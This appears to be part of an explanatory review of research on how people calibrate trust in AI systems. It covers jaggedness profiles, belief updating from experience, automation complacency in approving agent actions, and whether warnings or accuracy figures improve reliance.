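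Microsoft's article *ADeLe*, about the *Nature* version of the paper, reports that the ADeLe method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the paper's 2025 version, the AUCs for these two models were very close to that figure on familiar tasks, at 0.88 and 0.87, but were 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. AUC differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are right. Someone who predicted that o1 would answer every question correctly would be right 84% of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5.

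Both versions of the study examine whether software can predict an LLM's results. Users could benefit without seeing a demand profile, for instance if a service used one to pass difficult questions to a person. If users have to act on the predictions themselves, they need to understand what the numbers mean.

### Jaggedness profiles

Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose giving users and policymakers a simpler map of each model, a published chart with one bar per area of ability. The areas could be cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people use AI for. Practical skills may mean more to someone choosing a model, but one European list contains about 14,000 of them. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have only ten to twenty main categories, though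 it is less clear what a high score in one means for everyday work.

The height of each bar shows how the model compares with people. If *x* is the model's score on a test, μ the average human score and σ the standard deviation of human scores, the bar is

(*x* − μ)/σ,

cut off at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result does not dominate the chart. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the bars. It is zero if the model is better or worse than people by the same amount everywhere.

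Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's own models and two tests. AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles.

| Model | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average of the bars | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor on both tests. It was also less jagged, because it improved more on the puzzles, where its predecessor had been worse than people. With only two tests, this example shows how the calculation works but isn't evidence of a trend. Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to later research.

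The example also shows a weakness of the index. A perfect AIME score of 15 is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, while a perfect score on the puzzles is only 1.57 above it. A model that never made a mistake on either test would therefore have a *J* of 0.47. The index measures how far a model's pattern of strengths departs from the human one, so a user needs a different measure to find out where the model will fail.

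*J* also depends on which humans the model is compared with. The AIME comparison uses students who entered a mathematics competition. If it used ordinary adults instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its *J* would rise from 1.5 to about 2 without any change in the model. The separate bars are more useful than the index for deciding whether to hand over a particular task, as long as the chart shows which people and tests they are based on.

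The choice of test matters because tests with the same label can differ greatly in difficulty and in the abilities they require. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a harder one. Comparing the model with people partly corrects for difficulty, since people also do worse on harder tests, but it does not correct for tests that measure the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required many other abilities.

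Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with the strengths and weaknesses that its users perceive. A large difference could mean that users do not know how to get good results from the model, perhaps because they find prompts hard to write. It could also mean that the benchmarks leave out much of what people use the model for. Users might also be wrong about how well the model performs, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people can misjudge an AI's answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check the model's answers on the users' own tasks.

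Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness profiles might confuse people, and that jaggedness could be a passing stage in AI development. The profiles can also hide failures, because each bar is an average over the tasks in its category. If invoice reading had a single bar, the even system and the patchy one would have identical profiles. The import clerk would need a separate bar for foreign-currency invoices, and someone would first have to suspect that they were a separate kind of task.

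## Whether experience with a system corrects beliefs about it

Users who haven't been told where a system tends to fail may still find out by using it. To do so, they have to know which answers were wrong, and wrong answers have to be frequent enough to learn from. When both conditions hold, people can learn quickly.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out at once whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The simulated AI was right half the time in every condition, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy. The table shows how often participants judged correctly.

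| AI's stated confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to discount an AI that overstated its confidence and to give more credit to one that understated it. They had more difficulty when the AI's confidence was reversed, so that it was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. In that condition, 44% of participants failed to get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

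Frequent failures made learning easier under these conditions. An AI wrong half the time produces about 25 failures in 50 trials, while one wrong 1% of the time will probably produce none. Failures were also common in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, where most participants settled on the best division of work after 60 choices.

### Revising beliefs at half speed

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured how much each result changes a user's belief about an AI assistant's reliability. In their experiment, 240 American adults worked with a simulated assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Everyone did ten trials of each task, in varying order. After each trial, participants saw the assistant's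 answer and the correct one, then estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

Before each task, participants also stated what they would believe if the assistant's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. The researchers used these answers to work out how much evidence each starting belief was worth. For example, someone who starts at 80% and would drop to about 73% after one failure holds a belief worth ten earlier results, eight successes and two failures. If a starting belief is worth *n* results, Bayes' rule says that result number *t* should change it by

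(*f* − *m*)/(*n* + *t*),

where *f* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *m* is the belief that Bayes' rule prescribed just before that result.

Suppose this person then sees the assistant get five answers right and five wrong. Counting the imagined results, that makes 13 successes out of 20, so the belief should fall from 0.80 to 0.65. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as much as Bayes' rule required (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be full updating). In this example, half the required change would lower the belief only to 0.725.

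Whether more experience would close the gap depends on what "half speed" means. If people always make half of the Bayesian revision, their beliefs never reach the truth, because the Bayesian revisions shrink as evidence accumulates. If they count every result as half a result, they learn slowly but eventually reach it. The table shows how the same person's belief changes as the assistant continues to get half of its answers right.

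| Results seen | Full Bayesian updating | Half of every Bayesian step | Every result counts as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| 100 | 0.527 | 0.664 | 0.550 |
| 1,000 | 0.503 | 0.651 | 0.506 |

Ten trials per task are too few to show which pattern people follow over months of use.

Slow updating may also matter less than the strength of the starting belief. If the same person saw the assistant answer three of ten grammar questions correctly, full Bayesian updating would lower the belief to 0.55, and half-speed updating would lower it to 0.675. The true rate was 0.30, so two thirds of the error left after half-speed updating would come from the strong starting belief and the short trial.

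The estimate of one half has weaknesses. Many participants gave hypothetical answers that were inconsistent or otherwise unusable, and the strictest analysis kept only 3,430 revisions. Analyses with looser rules gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49. Errors in measuring how strongly participants held their starting beliefs would also tend to push the slope below 1, even if participants updated perfectly. But bids in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, which did not rely on stated beliefs, also changed too little in response to evidence.

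These results seem to conflict with the view that visible failures lower trust too much. But they are averages over successes and failures, so people could still react more strongly to failures than to successes. Dietvorst and colleagues' main result also concerned whether people chose to use the model, not how accurate they believed it was.

### Carrying a belief to the next task

Someone who has used a chatbot to correct grammar starts with some belief about how well it will plan a trip. In the three-task experiment, people who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because, under their rational benchmark, beliefs reset fully between unrelated tasks. They warn that a chatbot's fluent writing could raise people's expectations of its factual knowledge,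 and that a failure in one area could put people off features that work well.

A full reset is the right benchmark only for a user who thinks that success on one task is no guide to success on another. Suppose that across AI systems, success rates on two tasks have a correlation of ρ and vary by the same amount. The best linear forecast of a system's success rate on the new task is then

average on new task + ρ × (system's rate on old task − average on old task).

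If ρ is 0.35, a system that does 10 points better than average on the old task should do 3.5 points better than average on the new one. Participants who believed in a modest correlation were therefore right to carry over about as much as they did. Doing so didn't help them in this experiment because the researchers had fixed the three success rates in advance, which participants couldn't have known. For a real system, the right amount of carry-over depends on how unevenly it performs across tasks. A user who has seen it write good emails can infer a lot about how well it writes letters but very little about how well it does arithmetic.

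The figure of 3 to 4 points may also reflect lasting differences between people. Someone who is optimistic about AI in general will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first task taught them nothing. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. That comparison probably underestimates the carry-over, because it has only two observations per person and a high estimate at the start of the second task tends to raise the estimate at the end of it.

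The order of the tasks offers a cleaner test because the researchers assigned it. For every 10 points of accuracy the assistant gained in one task, people's starting belief in the next was 0.9 points higher. Coming from the picture task (90% correct) instead of the grammar task (30%) therefore raised the starting belief by about 5 points. Experience with one task affected expectations of another, but the kind of task may have played a part, since grammar was always the task with low accuracy.

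Beliefs within each task also moved slowly, so a carry-over of 5 points from a 60-point difference in accuracy is relatively larger than it may seem. With the starting belief from the worked example and half-speed updating, someone who saw nine successes out of ten would end up only 15 points more confident than someone who saw three. A carry-over of 5 points would be a third of that.

General attitudes made a larger difference. Starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly also started out more optimistic.

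### General beliefs and single cases

A user's overall opinion of a system can also affect how they judge a particular case. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, which they call exploratory, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) studied this with a simpler kind of AI, a decision tree that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation and working hours. It was right 77% of the time. Participants received no feedback, so the study shows how people judge cases when experience cannot correct them.

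The 240 participants first rated how well they and the AI could do the task in general. They then looked at 12 people's details, rated how well suited they and the AI were to each case, and decided who should make the prediction. A control group of 60 received no further information. A second group saw how income varied with the four characteristics, a third saw how the AI's accuracy varied with them, and a fourth saw both.

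In the control group, people whose general opinion of the AI was 10 points higher rated it 4.7 points higher on the individual cases. Spitzer and Holstein interpret this as anchoring, where people start from a general estimate and adjust it too little. In the group given both kinds of information, a 10-point difference in general opinion corresponded to a difference of only 1 point on the cases.

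A link between the two kinds of rating does not by itself show that people adjusted too little from their general opinion. The analysis uses each person's average over the 12 cases, which should be close to their general opinion if their beliefs are consistent. Two people whose general opinions differ by 10 points should then have averages that differ by about 10 points. A failure to distinguish between cases would be better evidence of anchoring. On average, a person's ratings of the AI did vary less from case to case than their ratings of themselves, with a standard deviation of 8 points for the AI and 12 for themselves. But the study does not compare this variation with how much the AI's chance of success really varied.

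Participants also rated the AI more favourably on individual cases than in general, a difference that Spitzer and Holstein call AI optimism. They found no such difference when participants rated themselves.

| Information shown | AI's rating on cases minus general rating |
|---|---|
| None | +9.8 points |
| How income varied | +6.5 points |
| How the AI's accuracy varied | +3.0 points |
| Both | +8.5 points |

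Only the group that saw the AI's accuracy alone had a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reported effect sizes imply that this group was about 7 points less optimistic than the control group and 5.5 points less optimistic than the group that also saw information about income, with a standard error of about 3 for each comparison. The second difference may well be due to chance, as it is strange that adding information about income should bring the optimism back.

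"Optimism" may also be the wrong word. People gave their general opinions by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a seven-point scale, but rated individual cases on a slider from 0 to 100, so the gap could come partly from the change of scale. The self-ratings used the same two scales and showed no gap, which makes this explanation less likely but still possible. More importantly, average general ratings in the four groups ranged from 65% to 72%, and average ratings on cases ranged from 68% to 75%. If these ratings are read as chances of success, people underestimated an AI that was right 77% of the time, and were more accurate when they rated individual cases.

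### Learning about rare events

The experiments so far involved an AI that failed often. Research on gambling suggests that people learn much less well from experience about rare events. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them by trying it.

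In one experiment, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a one in ten chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling outcomes from each option as often as they liked. People tend to choose as if a rare event were more likely than it is when they read about it, and less likely than it is when they learn from experience. Researchers call this the description–experience gap.

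This happens partly because people sample too little. The typical participant drew 15 outcomes from the two options together. Someone who drew seven or eight from the risky option had a 43% to 48% chance of never seeing the loss. People also gave recent draws more weight than earlier ones, so a loss seen early could have less effect on their choices.

The same thing happens to users of an AI system that fails once in 1,000 uses. After 200 uses each, about 82% of them have seen no failure, according to the clean-record formula. The other 18% have seen at least one, so the failure rate they have seen is at least 1 in 200, or at least five times the true rate. The average over all users is correct, but most users have reason to think the system is safer than it is, and a minority have reason to think it is much worse.

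Telling people the failure rate is not a simple fix for this, because someone who reads about a rare failure may give it too much weight. AI users also usually have some experience of their own and have heard about other people's, unlike participants in either of the two laboratory situations. The failures they hear about are likely to be the memorable ones.

### Why people stop checking

Users can learn from a system's failure only if they notice it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of research on how people monitor machines such as autopilots. It concludes that people pay less attention to automation that usually works, especially while doing other tasks. This tendency, called automation complacency, affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

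In a well-known experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about four in five when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. Participants whose only job was to watch the gauges did well in either case, so the constant reliability led people to look elsewhere rather than making them unable to spot faults.

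Looking elsewhere is often sensible. If a system fails with probability *p*, a missed failure costs *L*, and a check costs *c* and always finds the failure, then a check is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed error takes 200 minutes to repair. Checking saves time on average if more than 0.5% of outputs are wrong. Someone with good evidence that the failure rate is 0.1% should stop checking, and it would be unfair to call them complacent.

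A user who checks less sees fewer of the failures. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, so the user should check all of them, but the user checks only one in ten and counts the rest as correct. The user will then find failures in 0.5% of all outputs, the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile. A user who acted on that figure would stop checking a system that fails ten times as often. More use would not correct the mistake, because the user would count every unchecked error as a success.

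A more reliable system can let more errors through if its users check it less. If 10% of outputs are wrong and the user checks 95% of them, 0.5% of outputs are undetected errors. If an improved system gets only 1% wrong but the user now checks 40%, 0.6% are. Cook's blog post *The valley of medium reliability* gives the example of GPS. Drivers did not blindly trust early devices, and the devices became dangerous when they were good enough for people to trust them too much. He compares this with people who don't buy flood insurance because their area could flood but hasn't yet. Whether an improvement makes users less safe depends on how much they reduce their checking, which has to be measured.

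### How checking changes with use

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic first studied it, users had to approve each action by default but could switch to automatic approval. The Decoder reported that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom.

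Users kept supervising even as they approved less in advance. According to Anthropic's own account, reposted by The Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Anthropic thinks the shift suggests growing trust, but notes that some users may just have been changing a default setting to one they preferred. People who use a product for hundreds of sessions are also likely to be those for whom it works well.

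These figures don't show whether users would have caught a serious mistake. Anthropic tested that in a later study, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal one, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

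The decline fits automation complacency, since the earlier requests had presumably been harmless. But about 83% of testers missed the dangerous command even early on, so familiarity gained during the session explains only a small part of the problem. Testers who had reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start. All the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing human approval with its own automatic check, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

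In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to carry out an action. This rate alone doesn't mean they are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe. They reject 39% of its plans. They may look more carefully at a single plan than at one of a hundred small requests, or they may have more preferences about plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that people's tendency to over-rely on automated output varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

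Evidence from other settings is weaker. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) studied people who review AI-written code and found signs of habituation in how often they approved changes. The approval rate followed a steady trend, but the language of the reviews did not deteriorate, although the researchers had expected it to. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* found that the average number of revisions to clinical documents fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after clinicians began using AI, but this change did not differ significantly from that in a group without AI. Even a clear fall would have been hard to interpret, because people revise less both when drafts are better and when they read them less carefully.

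Long use of a system may also weaken people's ability to check it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors' detection rate in procedures done without AI fell after AI-assisted detection was introduced. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. If the AI was the cause, experience with it would have made those doctors worse at noticing what it missed, and so worse at judging its reliability.

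## Whether warnings about failures improve reliance

Users rarely discover on their own where a system fails, so developers may try to tell them. A warning can make people rely on the system less in every case, as a general notice that an AI makes mistakes might, or only where it is weak. Either effect could appear in a survey as lower trust, but the two have very different consequences.

Suppose a person judges 100 cases, 80 ordinary and 20 unusual, with an AI's help. The person alone gets 80% of each kind right. The AI gets 98% of the ordinary cases right and 60% of the unusual ones. The table shows the expected number of correct answers, including when a general warning makes the person follow the AI in only 70% of cases of each kind.

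| What the person does | Ordinary cases right (of 80) | Unusual cases right (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every case alone | 64.0 | 16.0 | 80.0 |
| Always follows the AI | 78.4 | 12.0 | 90.4 |
| Follows the AI in 70% of all cases | 74.1 | 13.2 | 87.3 |
| Follows the AI in ordinary cases only | 78.4 | 16.0 | 94.4 |

The general warning reduces the number of correct answers by about three, whereas a warning that leads the person to decide without the AI only in unusual cases increases it by four. The general warning prevents some mistakes in unusual cases but causes 3.6 times as many in ordinary ones, so it is worth giving only if a mistake in an unusual case does more than 3.6 times as much harm as one in an ordinary case.

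A warning about unusual cases can also lower accuracy if it makes people doubt the AI on ordinary ones. Suppose the person decides all the unusual cases alone but also takes over some of the ordinary ones. Deciding the unusual cases alone gains 4 correct answers, and taking over every ordinary case would lose 14.4, so the person does better than by always following the AI only if they take over fewer than 28% of the ordinary cases. The same limit applies to false alarms from an automatic signal that flags every unusual case.

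### Stated and observed accuracy

The simplest thing to tell users is the system's average accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much the stated accuracy matters once people have seen the system at work. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in 40 real speed dates had wanted to see their date again. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

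Some people read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier participants. All four statements were true, because the researchers had built four models with those scores, and all four made the same predictions for the 40 dates. After 20 dates, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

People who read a higher figure switched to the model's prediction more often and reported more trust in it. The effect was smaller after the feedback but did not disappear. In a second experiment, the feedback showed that the model had been right either 100% or 55% of the time. The stated figure still had an effect when people saw 100%, but at most a very small one when they saw 55%.

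This pattern is partly reasonable. The researchers had tested their models on 500 people, so a stated accuracy of 90% meant 450 correct predictions. Adding 16 correct predictions out of 20 gives 466 out of 520, or 89.6%, so feedback of 80% should hardly change the estimate if the new dates resemble the old ones. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, but 11 or fewer less than once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who sees a score that low should suspect that the test did not resemble their task, and should largely disregard the stated figure.

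*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same dating task but also displayed the model's confidence in each prediction. Higher confidence made people think the model was more likely to be right, but did not reliably make them follow it more. Stated and observed accuracy affected both how likely people thought the model was to be right and how much they followed it. The researchers suggest that people may have relied irrationally on accuracy they had observed in only a few trials. The main comparison was between models with higher and lower confidence, so it does not show whether people can use confidence to tell one model's good predictions from its bad ones.

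A system's average performance helps people decide whether to use it. In the 100-case example, someone who knows the AI's average and their own should follow the AI, but still doesn't know which cases to decide themselves.

### Telling people about a system's limitations

Describing a system's weaknesses can raise people's trust in it. In October 2025, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues had 418 people in the United Kingdom judge an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*). Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with the AI's score for how likely melanoma was, a score for how familiar the image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI most.

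Beforehand, everyone learned the system's overall accuracy and read one of five introductions:

- no examples;
- two examples in which the AI was confident;
- two examples in which it was not confident;
- one example of each;
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output even though the lesion was the same.

Participants who saw the demonstration rated their trust in the AI's predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples, and estimated its accuracy about 6 points higher. Both differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' general willingness to trust AI and their knowledge of the subject. The demonstration group also scored higher on a longer questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, but that difference was no longer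 significant after the same adjustment.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of disclosing the limitation, because the demonstration group also saw two examples. The group that saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration is a better comparison. Its trust in the predictions was only about 2 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The longer introduction may have raised trust simply because it contained more information.

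Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration, as the distance between participants' judgments and six benchmarks, such as the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases the participant saw. The demonstration group differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust in the predictions, and on four for estimated accuracy. The researchers conclude that disclosing limitations can affect calibration, but that the result depends on the measure.

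Moving everyone's trust by the same amount can improve or worsen this kind of calibration without making anyone better at telling the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. If the benchmark is 80%, raising average trust from 67 to 73 reduces the gap from 13 points to 7. If the benchmark is 60%, the same change widens the gap from 7 points to 13. The study asked for ratings rather than decisions, so it does not show whether the demonstration would have led people to reject more of the AI's mistakes.

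The choice of cases seemed to matter far more than the introduction. The set of 15 images participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust in the predictions, while the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants picked up on the quality of the predictions. But the AI's success rate differed between the sets, so the gap between trust and success would differ even if everyone gave every set a trust rating of 70. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Participants also never learned the true diagnoses, which would have made it hard for them to notice how well the AI was doing.

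Older research also found that information about faults can increase trust. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had an explanation of why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not warrant it. An explanation can therefore correct excessive distrust, but it can also reassure people who were right to be wary.

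A message can have this effect without explaining the errors. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people work with a simulated AI that identified either shapes or animals. These included familiar ones, such as a cat, and unfamiliar ones, such as a markhor. The AI did well at first, then badly, then well again. Before it recovered, some participants received an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better or a notice that the model had been updated.

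The AI's accuracy in the last phase was the same whichever message people read, but those who read about the update ended up trusting it more than they had before it failed. An update is a sensible reason to discount old mistakes, but this notice did not say what had changed, and the AI had only returned to performing well. Pareek and colleagues also found that people relied less on the AI for unfamiliar items after it began to misidentify familiar ones. This helps only if the AI's accuracy on familiar items rises and falls with its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

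Training people to operate a system is also different from teaching them where it fails. In the consultants' experiment, those who received an overview of how to prompt GPT-4 did worse on the brand case than those who used it without the overview.

### Accuracy on similar cases

A more precise warning gives the system's success rate on cases like the current one. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this kind of warning with 272 people in the United States. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice cases, they made 40 predictions for a bonus and learned after each one whether they were right.

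The AI was right in 80% of the cases. A control group worked without it. Of the other four groups, one saw only the AI's predictions, and another also read that it was right 80% of the time. A third saw its confidence in each prediction. The fourth saw the 80% figure together with the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals". To calculate this local accuracy, the researchers trained a second model to predict the AI's mistakes. The second model sorted people by their characteristics, and the local accuracy was the share of similar people that the AI had judged correctly.

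The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a low confidence score and a low local figure, and the other half with misleadingly high ones. The table shows how each type of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with seeing only its predictions.

| Information added | AI right | AI wrong, local figure and confidence low | AI wrong, local figure and confidence high |
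|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | +32% | +38% | +31% |
| Confidence in each prediction | +106% | −39% | +179% |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | +123% | −45% | +88% |

The overall figure increased reliance by about the same proportion whether the AI was right or wrong, but the increases for wrong predictions were not statistically significant. A high local figure made people follow the AI more, and a low one made them follow it less. Given these changes in odds, someone who would otherwise follow 80% of the AI's wrong predictions would follow about 69% of those with a low local figure and 88% of those with a high one.

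People who saw the local figure therefore used it, even when it was misleading. Across all the AI's mistakes, neither the local figure nor the confidence score significantly reduced how often people followed the AI. The better results came mainly from people following the AI more often when it was right.

The control group got 78% of the cases right. The average was 79.0% with predictions alone, 79.6% with the overall figure, 82.5% with the confidence scores and 81.5% with the local figure. Only the groups given confidence scores or the local figure did significantly better than the control group, which the researchers recruited separately. People scored about 2 points higher with the local figure than with the overall one, but the standard error of that difference, estimated from the spread of scores, is about 1.7 points. The experiment gives good evidence that local information changes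 when people follow an AI, but little evidence that it leads to more correct decisions than the overall figure does.

Behzad and colleagues suggest that the local figure calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence scores did. But the differences between these two groups were not statistically significant when the AI was wrong, and the confidence group scored a point higher overall. How often a low figure coincides with a mistake probably matters more. The researchers set that rate at half, but a developer's figures could do better or worse.

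*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) points to the same problem. It studied 210 people working with an AI on a puzzle in which the AI could misunderstand which piece an instruction meant. Hedged wording affected how confident people thought the AI was and what they decided, but it helped only when it appeared in the right places. Using the model's own imperfect estimate of its uncertainty as the signal could do more harm than good.

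Detailed information can also fail because people don't act on it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who make decisions with an AI. People appreciated a visual display of performance, but it did not improve their ability to follow good suggestions and reject bad ones, and they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Questions from the AI significantly improved this ability, perhaps because they make people think about a case before accepting the answer. Ventura and colleagues cite research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which making people commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance.

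Spitzer and Holstein also showed people how an AI's accuracy varied and, like Behzad and colleagues, used income prediction as the task. In that task, a few familiar characteristics define a group of similar cases. With a chatbot, it is harder to say which past questions are similar enough to a new one to give a useful accuracy figure.

### Knowing whether to take over

In the 100-case example, deciding the unusual cases without the AI helps only because the person gets 80% of them right. If these cases are also hard for people, and the person gets only 55% right, taking them over reduces the number of correct decisions from 90.4 to 89.4. People who are warned that the AI is weak on such cases still don't know whether they would do any better.

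Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, show that people benefit more from AI when they know their own ability. They asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Randomly chosen participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. These participants knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

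Caplin and colleagues measured people's calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched their success rate without the AI. Among equally able people, the AI improved accuracy by 20% more for each standard deviation of better calibration. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most. The researchers could assign the AI at random but not calibration, so well-calibrated people may also have differed in other ways that helped them use the advice.

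Telling people that an AI is unsure raises the same problem, since they may be just as unsure. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, propose guidance focused on capabilities to make up for the shortcomings of uncertainty displays. In the 100-case example, such guidance would have to convey that the AI gets 60% of unusual cases right and people get 80%. Where people do no better than the AI, users need another option, such as a specialist or a second test.

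### The missing test of worst-case figures

None of these experiments showed people a worst-case figure, such as the AI's success rate on the kind of case it handles worst, alongside or instead of an average. The local figure in the income experiment comes closest, but it changed from case to case and was often high. A single worst-case figure may be easier to misread, but it is also easier to publish because a developer needs to calculate it only once per test set.

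The 100-case example suggests a way to test whether warnings improve reliance. The table shows the best choice for someone who knows they are right 80% of the time, wants as many correct answers as possible and assumes the figures are accurate.

| Information about the AI | Best choice given this information | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90.4% of the time on average | Always follow | 90.4 |
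| Right 60% of the time on its worst kind of case | Decide alone, if they assume the figure applies to every case | 80.0 |
| Both figures, without naming the kind of case | Always follow | 90.4 |
| Both figures, naming the kind of case | Follow in ordinary cases only | 94.4 |

An experiment could randomly assign participants to these four groups or to a fifth that sees no figures. It should record separately how often people follow the AI in ordinary and unusual cases, because an overall trust rating could not show whether reliance fell only in unusual cases or in both. Participants would also need to see enough unusual cases. If one case in five is unusual, a session of 15 cases would include only three.

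Comparing the two groups that see both figures would be the most informative. If people can guess which cases are difficult, they might do nearly as well without being told. If they can't, the worst-case figure may only make them rely on the AI less in general. Scores in the income experiment had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With a similar spread, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference.

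The experiment should also vary how heavily mistakes count. If an error in an unusual case counts five times as much as one in an ordinary case, people who cannot tell the cases apart do better deciding every case themselves than always following the AI. Trusting the AI less in all cases would then be the right response to the worst-case figure. Half of the participants could also receive feedback after each case, to test whether the figure still influences people once they have seen how the AI performs. In the dating experiments, stated accuracy still influenced people after they had seen the model perform well.

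## Whether higher average skill brings consistent performance

A warning about an AI system's weak spots goes out of date when a better model replaces it. If better models were also more consistent, users would need fewer such warnings, because they could better predict the next case from a high average score. Researchers can only find out whether better models are more consistent by giving a system the same task several times, since a test that asks each question once can't show whether the answers vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recounts that when ten journalists asked New York City's business chatbot the same question, they got different wrong answers.

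### Succeeding every time

Developers often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. This is useful when someone can recognise a correct result and discard the rest. A system that issues refunds has to get every one of them right, so a better measure is pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service work. If the attempts are independent and the system succeeds on task *i* with probability *r*ᵢ, then over *N* tasks

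pass^*k* = (*r*₁ᵏ + *r*₂ᵏ + … + *r*_Nᵏ) / *N*.

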